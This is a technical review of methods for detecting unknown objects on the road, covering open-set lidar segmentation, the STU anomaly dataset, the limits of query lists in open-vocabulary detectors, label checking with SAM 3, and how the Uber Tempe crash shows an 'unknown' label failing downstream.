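Suppose U is −5 and every prototype has a spread of 1, which makes the second term zero. A car point at a squared distance of 2 from its nearest prototype scores −1 and joins that car. An armchair point at a squared distance of 16 scores −8 and is labelled unknown.

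DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points with close neighbours, then groups the unknown points using both their positions and their embeddings. Wong and colleagues measured the result with unknown quality (UQ), the mean IoU of the matched objects multiplied by recall. To test the grouping alone, they used the correct labels to remove all known points. UQ was 58% with positions alone, 70% with embeddings alone and 74% with both.

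The full system reached a UQ of 66% on TOR4D, a private driving dataset, and 62.5% on Rare4D, a private collection of 289 rare objects such as forklifts and horses. Wong and colleagues chose UQ, which does not penalise false alarms, because their annotators had labelled only removable things as separate objects. A flag attached to a building had no label of its own, so detecting it would have counted as a false alarm.

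Later systems kept the same order of steps. In *ElC-OIS*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2023) remove the known classes and the background with an ordinary segmentation network, then cluster what remains with a method adapted to laser scans. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) describes clustering at six successively shorter distance limits, which produces a tree of smaller and smaller segments instead of a single grouping.

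OSIS has probably seen many of its "unknown" objects in training, because TOR4D labels only vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road, and OSIS learns "unknown" from all the other points. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, point out that such methods have done poorly on truly unfamiliar objects in image tests. However, OSIS's modest drop in performance on Rare4D, which Wong and colleagues did not use for training, is some evidence in its favour.

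### Extra outputs and resized objects

REAL, a 2022 method by Cen and colleagues, simulates unknown objects by resizing known ones in the scan, as Kösel and colleagues later did for 3D detection. It adds output channels to the network and trains them to respond to the resized objects. In a second stage, the network learns new classes once labels are available. LiON, a later method, inserts shapes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, and learns a separate penalty for each point that applies when the network declines to classify it.

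Researchers usually tested these methods by hiding classes of SemanticKITTI, a dataset of labelled street scans. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) lists an AP of 20% for REAL, 45% for LiON and 54% for plain maximum logit. The maximum logit result comes from a different network, so it does not show that the extra training was useless. The results may also come from tests with different hidden classes, because Li and colleagues hide "other structure" and "other object", whereas REAL's original test hid "other vehicle".

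Hiding classes is a weak test because the hidden objects remain in the training scans and cover few kinds of object. Results on bins and advertising posts, for example, are poor evidence of how well a method would detect a ladder in the lane.

### The STU dataset

STU was the first public dataset of road anomalies with dense labels for high-resolution laser scans. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 72 sequences with a 128-beam scanner and eight cameras. Nineteen sequences with anomalies form the validation set and 51 form a closed test set. The other two contain no anomalies and are used for training and checking the known classes.

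Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects on quiet roads for 68 of the 70 anomaly sequences, while two spotters watched for traffic. The objects include chairs, ladders, balloons, yoga mats and a surfboard. The team checked the miscellaneous objects in the training data and chose others that did not appear there. In the remaining two sequences, the car came across objects on public roads, including a bucket on a highway.

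Each point has one of three labels:

- **Inlier:** it belongs to a class the network learned, such as car or road.
- **Anomaly:** it belongs to an unknown object that could endanger the car.
- **Unlabelled:** its status is doubtful, or it belongs to something like a parking meter or lamp, which the training scans contain but do not name.

The evaluation skips unlabelled points, so flagging an unlabelled object such as a parking meter does not affect a system's score. It also skips points more than 50 metres away and objects with fewer than five points.

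### Why AUROC is high and AP is low

The strongest original baseline is a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of three separately trained copies of Mask4Former-3D, a mask-based network for laser scans. It has an AUROC of 90.9% on the validation set but an AP of only 6.9%.

A scan has about 100,000 points, of which about 30 are anomalous and 36,900 are inliers, based on the average shares that Nekrasov and colleagues report. An AUROC of 90.9% means that, on average, 9.1% of inliers (about 3,400 points) score higher than an anomalous point. These inliers outnumber the anomalous points by over a hundred to one. The ensemble's FPR95, with anomalies as the positive class, is 37%, so finding 28 or 29 of the 30 anomalous points would also flag about 13,800 inliers.

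Even so, the ensemble is far better than chance, since random scores would have an AP of about 0.08%. Its errors often have high confidence, as in one scan where the network labels a chair on the road "other vehicle".

Nekrasov and colleagues also ran image methods on the front camera and scored the laser points within its view. RbA (rejected by all) had an AP of 37% but an FPR95 of 75%. They attribute the false alarms partly to labelling differences, because the image networks were trained on Cityscapes, which leaves the backs of traffic signs unlabelled. These figures cover only the area in front of the car, so they are not directly comparable with the ensemble's.

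### Relative Energy Learning

Li and colleagues added a small branch to Mask4Former-3D that computes two logits for each known class. The "positive" one collects evidence for the class and the "negative" one collects evidence that the point is unknown. The OOD score, called relative energy, compares the two groups:

$$\Delta E=\ln\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{negative}}e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i\in\text{positive}}e^{z_i}}$$

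Suppose the known classes are vehicle, person and road.

| Point | Positive logits | Negative logits | Relative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6, 1, 0 | −2, −3, −3 | −7.5 |
| Armchair | 1, 0, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1.0 |

A positive score means that the negative channels have more than half of the softmax probability. For the armchair, they have 73%. Adding the same number to all six logits does not change the score, so its zero point is not arbitrary, unlike that of the ordinary energy score.

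The negative channels need examples of unknown objects. Pasting in objects from other datasets is awkward, because the spacing of laser points depends on the scanner and the distance. Li and colleagues make outliers from the road itself with a procedure called Point Raise:

1. Pick a random road point and take its neighbours within a radius of 0.25 to 0.75 metres.
2. Pull the more distant points towards the scanner, so that the patch becomes more compact.
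3. Lift each point by a random height between 0.25 and 0.75 metres, and label the patch "unknown".

With the chosen setting, a patch that stretches from 10 to 11 metres away shrinks to about half a metre deep. Training then lowers the relative energy of known points and increases that of raised points, with each raised point counting 100 times as much as a known point.

On the STU test set, AP rose from 5.2% for the ensemble to 10.2%, and FPR95 fell from 58% to 22%. Most of the gain in AP came from using raised points as outliers. On the validation set, AP was 10.7% with raised points but 1.5% with unlabelled points instead. With the same raised points, the VOS loss gave an AP of 9.8%. The new score therefore added less than one percentage point of AP, although it cut FPR95 from 25% to 10%.

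### Neural Distribution Prior

The same group's next method, published in April 2026, changed the outliers, the score and the use of unlabelled points.

The new outliers are raised patches of road shaped by Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that graphics artists use for terrain and clouds. The procedure takes a road patch with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres and computes a noise value for each point. It selects the 30% of points with the highest values, lifts each by up to 0.4 metres in proportion to its noise value, and then keeps the largest connected group. Neighbouring points have similar noise values, so the result is a smooth lump with an irregular outline. Point Raise instead lifts every point by an independent random amount.

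**Score.** The network again has positive and negative channels, and the score is

$$S=W\ln\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{all}}e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i\in\text{positive}}e^{z_i}}=W\ln\big(1+e^{\Delta E}\big)$$

Without the weight W, this score would rank points in exactly the same order as relative energy.

The learned weight is meant to correct for rare classes. Vegetation makes up more than a quarter of SemanticKITTI's points, while people and bicycles each make up less than 1%, so a network's predictions for bicycles can be uncertain simply because it was trained on few of them. The method stores a learned vector for each output channel and compares each point's logits with these vectors through attention, which gives more influence to the vectors that match best. This produces a weight of at least 1, which multiplies the point's score. For example, if a bicycle point has an unweighted score of 0.7 and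 an armchair point has 0.6, weights of 1 and 2 change the scores to 0.7 and 1.2, so the armchair correctly ranks as more unknown.

**Soft labels.** Unlabelled points may belong to unknown objects, but many belong to the same few things, such as bins and lamps. The training loss therefore treats them more gently than the raised patches. With q as the predicted probability that a point is unknown, the extra loss is

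$$\mathcal L_{\text{soft}}=\mathbb E_{\text{known}}[q]+\mathbb E_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\max(0,\ 0.9-q)\big]$$

An unlabelled point adds nothing to the loss once q reaches 0.9. (The printed loss for the raised patches has its signs reversed and would train known points to score as unknown. The rest of the method requires the opposite.)

Li and colleagues tested the parts on the STU validation set.

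| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled points only | 2.1% | 22.5% |
| Unlabelled points and raised patches, treated alike | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| Raised patches and soft labels, without the learned weight | 58.7% | 3.0% |
| Raised patches and learned weight, without soft labels | 67.1% | 1.9% |
| Complete method | 74.2% | 1.4% |

The learned weight added about 16 points of AP. With a smaller network, it raised AP from 58% to 70%. A fixed correction based on how often each class occurs did much worse. With the ordinary energy score, the fixed correction lowered AP from 57% to 24%, while the learned weight raised it to 67%.

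But even without the weight, AP is 58.7%, more than five times the 10.7% for Relative Energy Learning. The two unweighted scores rank points identically, so the form of the score cannot explain the gap. The smoother patches are a likely cause, but the training also changed in other ways. For example, each outlier point now counts 10,000 times as much as a known point. Li and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of patch with everything else held constant.

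The exact value of the soft label matters little, since a target of 1.0 gave an AP of 73%. Treating unlabelled points and raised patches differently probably helps because of the gentler loss, not because the soft label is 0.9.

### How much better is it?

The complete method has an AP of 61.3% on the STU test set. Li and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the previous best result, which they take to be the ensemble's 5.2%. Their paper cites Relative Energy Learning but omits its AP of 10.2% from the STU tables. The improvement over that result is about sixfold.

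*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) presents LIDO, which trains without outliers. The paper appeared in the same month, so Li and colleagues probably could not have included it. One part of the network pulls the features of known points towards class prototypes, and another makes their feature vectors long. A point is suspicious if it is far from every prototype, if its class probabilities are spread out or if its feature vector is short.

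| Method | Outliers in training | Validation AP | Test AP | Test FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | none | 2.0% | 1.0% | 81.5% |
| Deep ensemble | none | 6.9% | 5.2% | 58.1% |
| Relative Energy Learning | raised road points | 10.7% | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| LIDO | none | 27.5% | 15.0% | 34.3% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | Perlin patches, unlabelled points | 74.2% | 61.3% | 3.3% |

Neural Distribution Prior's test AP is about four times LIDO's. But in the example scan, an FPR95 of 3.3% would still mean about 1,200 points wrongly flagged as unknown, alongside 28 or 29 flagged correctly. The test AP is more reliable than the validation results, because Li and colleagues compared settings on the validation set.

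Performance still drops sharply with distance. On the validation set, LIDO's AP is above 40% within 20 metres, 5.5% between 20 and 30 metres, and 0.2% between 30 and 40 metres. The ensemble's AP falls in the same way. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in just over two seconds. Li and colleagues report no breakdown by distance for Neural Distribution Prior, so its high overall AP could come mostly from nearby objects, which return the most points.

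### From anomalous points to separate objects

Li and colleagues cluster the flagged points into objects with DBSCAN, as Wong and colleagues did. STU counts an object as found if its IoU with a cluster is above 50%. It reports both UQ and panoptic quality (PQ), which also penalises false objects. The precision column below is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores on the test set.

| Method | Objects found (recall) | Precision | UQ | PQ |
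|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 26.1% | 1% | 21.7% | 1.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 16.8% | 8% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| Relative Energy Learning | 34.0% | 7% | 28.3% | 9.7% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 25.6% | 40% | 20.4% | 25.0% |

Neural Distribution Prior finds fewer objects than Relative Energy Learning and about as many as maximum logit. But two in five of the objects it reports are real, compared with about one in a hundred for maximum logit. Part of the difference in recall may come from the threshold, since a looser one would flag more points and perhaps find more objects.

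Three quarters of the test objects still have no good match. Some may be partly marked but outlined too poorly to pass the 50% limit, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are inexact. Recall was 50.5% on the validation set and about half that on the test set, a much steeper fall than in AP.

### Bumps in the road

The two methods by Li and colleagues create every artificial outlier by moving a piece of road upwards. STU's anomalies are mostly objects less than a metre high that stand on a road. The training examples therefore match the test anomalies in position and rough size, which could inflate the results. A network that learned only to detect things sticking up from the road would do well on buckets and bags, but it might miss a branch hanging over the lane or a mattress against a kerb.

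Unlike real objects, the raised patches also have no legs or undersides and leave no empty shadow behind them. Li and colleagues note that Perlin noise does not model this occlusion but find that it works well in practice.

Some evidence suggests that the networks learn to recognise more than bumps. In selected examples from Li and colleagues, Neural Distribution Prior marks fallen branches and yoga mats, neither of which looks much like a smooth lump. On SemanticKITTI's hidden classes, which include bins and signs beside the road, it has an AP of 70%, compared with 54% for maximum logit on the same type of network. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the soft labels train the network on unlabelled points, which appear to include the same kinds of object. Relative Energy Learning provides better evidence, because it reached 67% with raised road points as its only outliers,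 so what it learned does carry over to objects off the road.

The patches might also make models worse at recognising real road. On STU's one validation sequence with full labels, PQ for the road class fell from 71% to 40% with Neural Distribution Prior, although the average over all classes hardly changed. On SemanticKITTI, road stayed at 93%, so the drop may be specific to that sequence.

Mosco and colleagues built test sets that could help to settle the question. They insert 3D models of household objects, such as bathtubs, pianos and toilets, into real scans from three datasets. They remove the scan points that each object would hide, and keep only the points on the object that the scanner's beams would hit. Each dataset has one version with at most one object per scan and another with up to four. In the second version of two of the datasets, objects can also stand on pavements and other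 flat ground beside the road.

No method tested exceeded an AP of 24% on any version. LIDO did worse than plain maximum logit on the nuScenes scans, which come from a scanner with only 32 beams. Comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of object position, because the one with objects off the road also has about three times as many objects, which tends to raise AP.

Mosco and colleagues did not test either of the methods that train on raised road. Running both on these scans, and reporting recall separately for objects on and off the road, would show how well this training works in each case. The test would still not cover the hanging branch, because every inserted object stands on flat ground.

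## Models prompted with text and the limits of a query list

An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around whatever a user names in text. If the user asks only for vehicles, people and road surface, an armchair in the lane is still an unknown object, even if the detector saw many armchairs in training.

### Matching regions with names

An image encoder turns each candidate region into a vector v, and a text encoder turns each name k in the query set Q into a vector t_k. Training pulls the vectors of matching images and texts together. The detector then gives the region the name whose vector points in the most similar direction:

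$$\hat y=\arg\max_{k\in Q}\ \cos(v,t_k)$$

Many models also multiply the cosines by a constant, about 100 in CLIP, and apply softmax. Suppose the armchair's region has a cosine of 0.24 with "vehicle", 0.20 with "person" and 0.22 with "road surface". Softmax gives "vehicle" a probability of 87%. If the user adds "armchair" to the list and its cosine is 0.29, "armchair" gets 99% and "vehicle" less than 1%. The image and the model are the same in both cases, so the list alone caused the error.

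The query set is therefore a closed set, like the class list of an ordinary classifier. Some models score each name separately, so all the scores can be low, but they still need a threshold to separate weak matches from real ones.

### Asking only for absent classes

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this weakness in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They ran every image through each model twice. The first run used all the dataset's class names, and they took the correct predictions from it. For the second run, they removed the name of every class in the image, so any prediction had to be wrong. A useful confidence score should rank the correct predictions from the first run above the errors from the second.

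None of the tested scores separated correct predictions from wrong ones well. Six classifiers, including CLIP, were tested on 50,000 ImageNet images. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions, only 46% to 58% of the accepted predictions were correct. For seven detectors tested on 4,952 COCO images, only 5.9% to 21.9% were correct. When the threshold was strict enough that 95% of accepted predictions were correct, it rejected more than half of the detectors' correct boxes and almost 90% or more of the classifiers' correct predictions.

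The detectors' precision is low partly because they output so many boxes. Miller and colleagues set no minimum confidence, and one detector, OV-DETR, produced 300 boxes per image. Accepting all of them would give a precision of about 1%. OV-DETR reached 5.9%, so the score does separate some errors from correct detections. Testing on images that contain none of the named classes is also harsher than most real use. The results at 95% precision are more worrying, because they depend on confident errors, which a minimum confidence would not remove.

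More accurate classifiers were also better at rejecting unknown classes, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary classifiers. The detectors did not show this pattern. ViLD had the highest mAP of the seven but was the worst at separating correct boxes from errors.

### Longer lists and meaningless names

Querying the model with every noun in the dictionary would supply the missing names, but it could also introduce new errors. Miller and colleagues tried a version of this with classifiers, adding classes that were related, but not too closely, to those in ImageNet. Both accuracy and the ability to reject unknown classes got worse as the list grew, because each extra name is another possible wrong answer.

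They also tried negative prompts, extra entries that stand for "none of these". The model rejects an input if its closest match is a negative prompt. Some of these prompts were random strings such as "braxl", and others were random vectors with about the same mean and spread as the vectors of real names. Adding 2,500 random strings to ImageBind, one of the classifiers, cut its errors on absent classes from 50,000 to 22,872. But its ordinary accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because many known objects also matched a random string best.

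The detectors responded very differently from one another.

| Detector | Negative prompts added | Precision at 95% recall | Correct boxes | Known mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | none | 5.9% | 15,818 | 43.0% |
| OV-DETR | 100 random vectors | 18.2% | 14,699 | 42.6% |
| ViLD | none | 7.5% | 16,011 | 46.4% |
| ViLD | 100 random strings | 2.7% | 15,772 | 47.3% |
| VLDet | none | 21.9% | 14,751 | 40.6% |
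| VLDet | 5 random vectors | 91.3% | 8,464 | 25.8% |
| Detic | none | 8.1% | 14,670 | 39.1% |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 100% | 371 | 0.7% |

Recall here covers only the correct boxes that remain after the negative prompts are applied, which is how Detic can reach perfect precision while losing 97% of its correct boxes. OV-DETR had the best trade-off, but four in five of its accepted boxes were still wrong.

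### Why some detectors find tractors in photographs of dogs

Newer detectors make the same kind of error. In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) prompted eight models with one class name at a time. They used images from LVIS, a dataset whose annotators have confirmed that certain classes are absent from each image. At a confidence threshold of 25%, one version of LLMDet produced an average of 2.4 false boxes for each absent class. In the example behind the paper's title, Grounding DINO detected a "tractor" with high confidence in a picture of a golden retriever.

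The problem was much worse in early-fusion detectors, which mix the text into the image features before predicting boxes. They use attention, a weighted average whose weights over the words of the prompt must sum to one. If the only word is "tractor", attention adds some of its meaning to the features of every part of the image, including the dog, so the closed-set assumption is also built into the network. Adding the name of something present, such as "grass", usually removes the false tractor detection, but adding more absent names does not.

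Ruis and colleagues therefore add attention sinks, which are neutral tokens that can absorb the unwanted attention. The system discards any box that the detector classifies as a sink. They measured AP with the threshold set to allow one false box per 100 absent names. For the smallest LLMDet, sinks raised AP from 4.5% to 22.3%. OV-DINO, which they classify as comparing text and image features only at the end, reached 27.4% without sinks. Most of the remaining errors involved near unknowns, such as a Labrador detected as a cocker spaniel.

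A short list can cause errors even when some of the named objects are present. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, give the example of a user who asks for bowls but not vases, and gets a vase labelled "bowl". They measured the effect on COCO by querying eight classes at a time. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the AP of the large version of Grounding DINO on the eight classes fell from 72.0% with all 80 names in the prompt to 55.8% with only those eight. Boxes with a queried label covered 52% of the objects whose names were missing from the prompt, counting boxes with a confidence as low as 5%.

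Adding the names of other objects in the image recovered 12.4 points, even though the detector was not allowed to report them. Adding the same number of names of objects that were not in the image recovered only 0.7 points. So a longer list can help this kind of detector if the added names match objects in the image.

Their method, NoM, uses CLIP to choose eight likely names from a bank of 1,203. It drops any that are closely related to the queried classes, because a name such as "train carriage" could lower the score of a real train. The detector processes the image with both the queried names and the remaining extra names, but can report only the queried ones. AP rose to 68.6%, and the number of mislabelled objects fell from 52 to 11 per 100. Most of the gain remained when Zhang and colleagues removed the COCO names from the bank, so the exact name is often unnecessary. When the query list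 was already complete, the extra names lowered AP slightly. Short query lists did little harm to detectors whose image features do not depend on the text.

NoM could stop a detector from labelling the armchair "vehicle", but the armchair would then disappear from the output, because the method never reports an "unknown" object.

### Training SAM 3 to report absence

SAM 3, the model that several segmentation methods use to outline regions, takes one short phrase at a time and returns every matching object. To help it recognise when there is no match, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, split the score into two parts. A "presence token" estimates from the whole image whether the named thing is there at all. Each candidate region then has to answer a narrower question, whether it matches the phrase if the thing is present. The final score is the product:

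$$s_i=P(\text{present})\times P(\text{region } i \text{ matches}\mid\text{present})$$

If the phrase is "person" and the armchair's region matches at 0.7, a presence probability of 0.1 reduces the score to 0.07.

The training data mattered more than the presence token. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 on about 4 million different phrases, including "hard negatives", which name absent things that the model is likely to find anyway. They scored its decisions about whether something was present with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The coefficient rose from 0.44 without hard negatives to 0.62 with five per image and 0.68 with 30, while the outlines of objects that were present hardly changed in accuracy. In a separate comparison, the presence token raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82 but made the outlines slightly worse. The coefficient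 for people is 0.94.

This makes little difference to scores on standard tests. On COCO, SAM 3 has a box AP of 56.4% and LLMDet 55.6%. On SA-Co, a benchmark with hard negatives, SAM 3 scores 55.7, LLMDet 6.8 and people 74.0 on a measure that combines presence and localisation. SAM 3 has an advantage on SA-Co because its training data came from the same annotation process. The measure also ignores predictions with a confidence below 50%, which penalises detectors that give correct boxes low confidence. Even so, the gap is too large for COCO to be a good guide to how a detector handles absent classes.

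SAM 3 doesn't have to assign one of the prompted names to each region, so it can return nothing for "vehicle", "person" and "road surface" where the armchair is. But it would also return nothing if that region were empty, so the system needs other evidence that something is there before it can conclude that the region contains an unknown object.

### Using a foundation model to check a detector

An ordinary closed-set detector can supply that evidence. It draws a box and labels it, and a larger model checks whether the label fits.

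RONIN, introduced by Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting*, detects out-of-distribution (OOD) objects by repainting them. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images from text, to fill the object's box with a new object of the predicted class. A car labelled "vehicle" should look similar after repainting, while an armchair labelled "vehicle" should look very different. RONIN then uses CLIP to measure how well the original and repainted objects each match the label and how similar they are to each other, and combines the three similarities into an OOD score.

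SAM3-O2D2, the method from Görnhardt and colleagues, replaces the repainting with a direct query:

1. Run the detector and collect the classes it predicts.
2. Prompt SAM 3 once with each of these class names.
3. For each of the detector's boxes, find the SAM 3 boxes for the same name that overlap it with an IoU of at least 0.2.
4. Take the highest confidence among them. If it is below a threshold, or if there is no such box, mark the object as unknown.

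If the detector labels both a car and the armchair "vehicle", SAM 3 should return a box only for the car. No part of the system needs further training.

RUNA and UNI-OOD also check labels with CLIP, but they fine-tune small added modules on a few known examples. RUNA combines features of the object with those of the whole image, and UNI-OOD processes the object and its background separately. The table gives the AUROC that Görnhardt and colleagues list for the four methods and names the known data first.

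| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNA | 92.5% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| UNI-OOD | 95.1% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 98.5% |
| RONIN | 92.3% | 93.1% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 97.5% | 94.6% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

SAM3-O2D2 takes about 0.1 seconds per frame on an A100 data-centre GPU, not counting the detector, while the fastest version of RONIN takes 0.48 seconds. SAM3-O2D2 also does much better on small objects. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data and COCO as the unknown, RONIN's AUROC fell from 94.7% on large objects to 51.1% on small ones, which is close to guessing, while SAM3-O2D2's fell from 98.3% to 90.8%. Randomly shifting the edges of the boxes also hurt RONIN but had almost no effect on SAM3-O2D2.

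These figures cannot be compared directly with those of PLUM and other training-free scores on the full benchmark. The tests of RONIN and SAM3-O2D2 used only the first 400 images of PASCAL-VOC, COCO and OpenImages and the first 200 of BDD100K, and they used Deformable DETR instead of Faster R-CNN as the detector. The choice of images greatly affected RONIN's results. On the full test sets with BDD100K as the known data, its AUROC dropped to 78.4% against COCO and 83.9% against OpenImages, while SAM3-O2D2 stayed at about 98% on both.

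A more realistic test used the full COCO validation set, where known and unknown objects can appear in the same image. SAM3-O2D2 had an AUROC of 94.1% and accepted 16% of the unknown objects when it accepted 95% of the known ones. RONIN had an AUROC of 81.7% and accepted 51%. Because both kinds of object come from the same dataset, differences in photographic style can't explain the result. The overlap rule is needed for these mixed images. SAM3-O2D2 did even better on the standard benchmark when any SAM 3 box in the image could confirm a label, but in a mixed image a real cow could then confirm an elephant labelled "cow".

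Görnhardt and colleagues used a threshold at which the check rejected 5% of the boxes on known images. They attribute nearly all of these rejections to mistakes by the detector, such as a wrong label or an empty box. SAM 3 failed to confirm a correctly detected object in only 0.27% of cases. A rejected box may therefore contain an unknown object, a mislabelled known one or nothing, and the check does not distinguish between them.

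Some of the remaining mistakes come from the PASCAL-VOC class names. In one image, SAM 3 did not confirm the label "chair" for a chair that looked more like an armchair, so the system marked a known object as unknown. In another, SAM 3 accepted a pineapple as a "potted plant".

The check also cannot run when the detector draws no box. This happened in 37% to 76% of the images chosen to contain unknown objects, depending on the training data and the test set.

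### Giving the detector an "unknown" prompt

A text-prompted detector could instead look for unknown objects itself if it had a suitable prompt. The word "object" is a natural choice, but it also matches every known object. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, correct for this with a technique called open-world embedding learning. They first tune the text vectors of the known classes on labelled images, leaving the rest of the detector unchanged. They then build a vector for "unknown" by subtracting the average direction of the known classes from the vector for "object":

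$$w_{\text{unknown}}=w_{\text{object}}-\alpha\,\frac{\bar w}{\lVert\bar w\rVert}$$

Here w̄ is the mean of the known class vectors after scaling each to length one, and α controls how much of it to subtract. Suppose the vectors are two-dimensional, the known classes point on average along (1, 0), and "object" is (0.8, 0.6). With α = 0.5, the new vector is (0.3, 0.6). Its cosine with the known direction is 0.45, down from 0.8. An armchair whose vector points along (0.5, 0.87) has a cosine of nearly 1.0 with the new vector, up from 0.92 with the original. When the user adds a class, the detector can recompute the new vector without retraining.

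This prompt is meant for objects that are unlike the known classes. Unknown objects that resemble a known class would still match its name, so Li and colleagues also train a small network for each known class that pulls the features of objects in that class towards a fixed point. If a box has a known label but its features lie far from these points, the detector changes the label to "unknown".

They added both parts to YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, and compared the result with YOLO-World prompted with the known names and "object". On the usual COCO-based benchmark, recall of unknown objects rose from 16.6% to 73.5%, and the number of unknown objects given a known label fell from 9,070 to 1,038. On a second benchmark, made from nuScenes driving scenes, they also tested the parts separately.

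| Version, tested on driving scenes | Unknown recall | Unknowns given a known label | Known mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World with "object" | 2.1% | 12,316 | 21.8% |
| Tuned class vectors and "unknown" prompt | 24.5% | 18,241 | 30.0% |
| Tuned class vectors, "object" and distance check | 28.8% | 1,653 | 28.2% |
| Complete method | 45.5% | 1,724 | 28.1% |

With the "unknown" prompt, the detector found many more objects, but without the distance check it also gave more of them a wrong label. The study reports no precision for unknown objects, so part of the gain in recall may come from drawing more boxes.

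### Has broad pre-training removed the problem?

The case for pre-training is based on results like those of Zohar and colleagues. Their text-prompted detector recalled 69% of the "unknown" COCO objects when prompted only with "object", and 86% when prompted with the true names of the unknown classes.

But the detector had almost certainly seen these classes before, because its training included Objects365 and Visual Genome, two large collections of labelled everyday objects. The same doubt applies to SAM3-O2D2, because SAM 3's millions of training phrases very probably cover the animals and household objects in COCO and OpenImages. The SAM3-O2D2 results show how well a broadly trained model can correct a narrowly trained detector, but they provide little evidence about objects that are new to both models.

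A model can also fail to recognise an object that appeared in its training data if the prompts leave out the object's name. In the first stage of the driving benchmark, the known classes are all vehicles, so pedestrians count as unknown. YOLO-World's training data must have included many people, yet with vehicle names and "object" as its prompts, the model found only 2.1% of the unknown objects. The errors that Miller and colleagues measured also involved common classes that the models could identify when given the right name.

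The opposite test supplies the name but uses unfamiliar images. When Zohar and colleagues gave the larger detector the true names of the hidden classes, its AP for them was 35% on underwater photographs, 12% on images from a video game, and between 1% and 2.4% on aerial images, hand X-rays and images of brain surgery. Both the objects and the type of image are unusual, so the test does not show how much each contributed to the failure.

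Separating the two would require ordinary photographs of objects that appear nowhere in the training data, which is very hard to prove for a model trained on much of the web. Generated images offer more control, and *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* uses them to search for systematic failures. The more immediate problem for the armchair is that its name is missing from the query list, so a model can fail to report it even after seeing many armchairs in training.

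## Using an "unknown" label in a perception stack

Labelling an armchair in the road "unknown" helps only if the car then slows down or steers around it. The label has to pass through fusion, tracking and prediction to reach the planner, and these stages need information that the label doesn't provide.

### From the detector to the planner

Suppose a camera-based detector draws a box around the armchair, and an OOD score changes its label from "vehicle" to "unknown". Four more stages follow:

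1. **Fusion** merges the camera, laser and radar data into one list of objects. The camera box gives a direction but only a rough distance, so fusion needs the matching laser points to find the armchair's position and extent. It also has to settle disagreements. If the camera gives "unknown" 70% and the laser detector gives "vehicle" 80%, a rule that keeps the more confident label deletes the flag.
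2. **Tracking** links detections of the same object across frames and works out its speed. An object 7 metres to the side of the car's path, and 5.6 metres from it one second later, is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in another four seconds.
3. **Prediction** estimates where the object will go next. Cars usually follow lanes, but "unknown" covers both armchairs and runaway goats, so the measured motion is the best evidence available.
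4. **The planner** decides whether to continue, slow down, steer or stop. Besides position, extent and motion, it needs to know whether the car can safely drive over the object.

The last question is often the hardest, because an empty cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size look almost identical in laser scanner data. Low objects can also be dangerous. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) quotes a crash report in which a car in autonomous mode hit debris in its lane. The debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on.

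### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes in unusual detail what the car's perception stack did with an "unknown" label.

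Uber's software labelled unknown objects "other". It assumed they were static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from laser) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
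| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it used maximum braking only when that could still prevent a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph.

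Earlier braking could have stopped the car before impact. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, stopping from about 44 mph takes roughly 40 metres. The car was about 50 metres from the pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. A tracker that kept her history through the label changes would have had a good chance of predicting her path in time.

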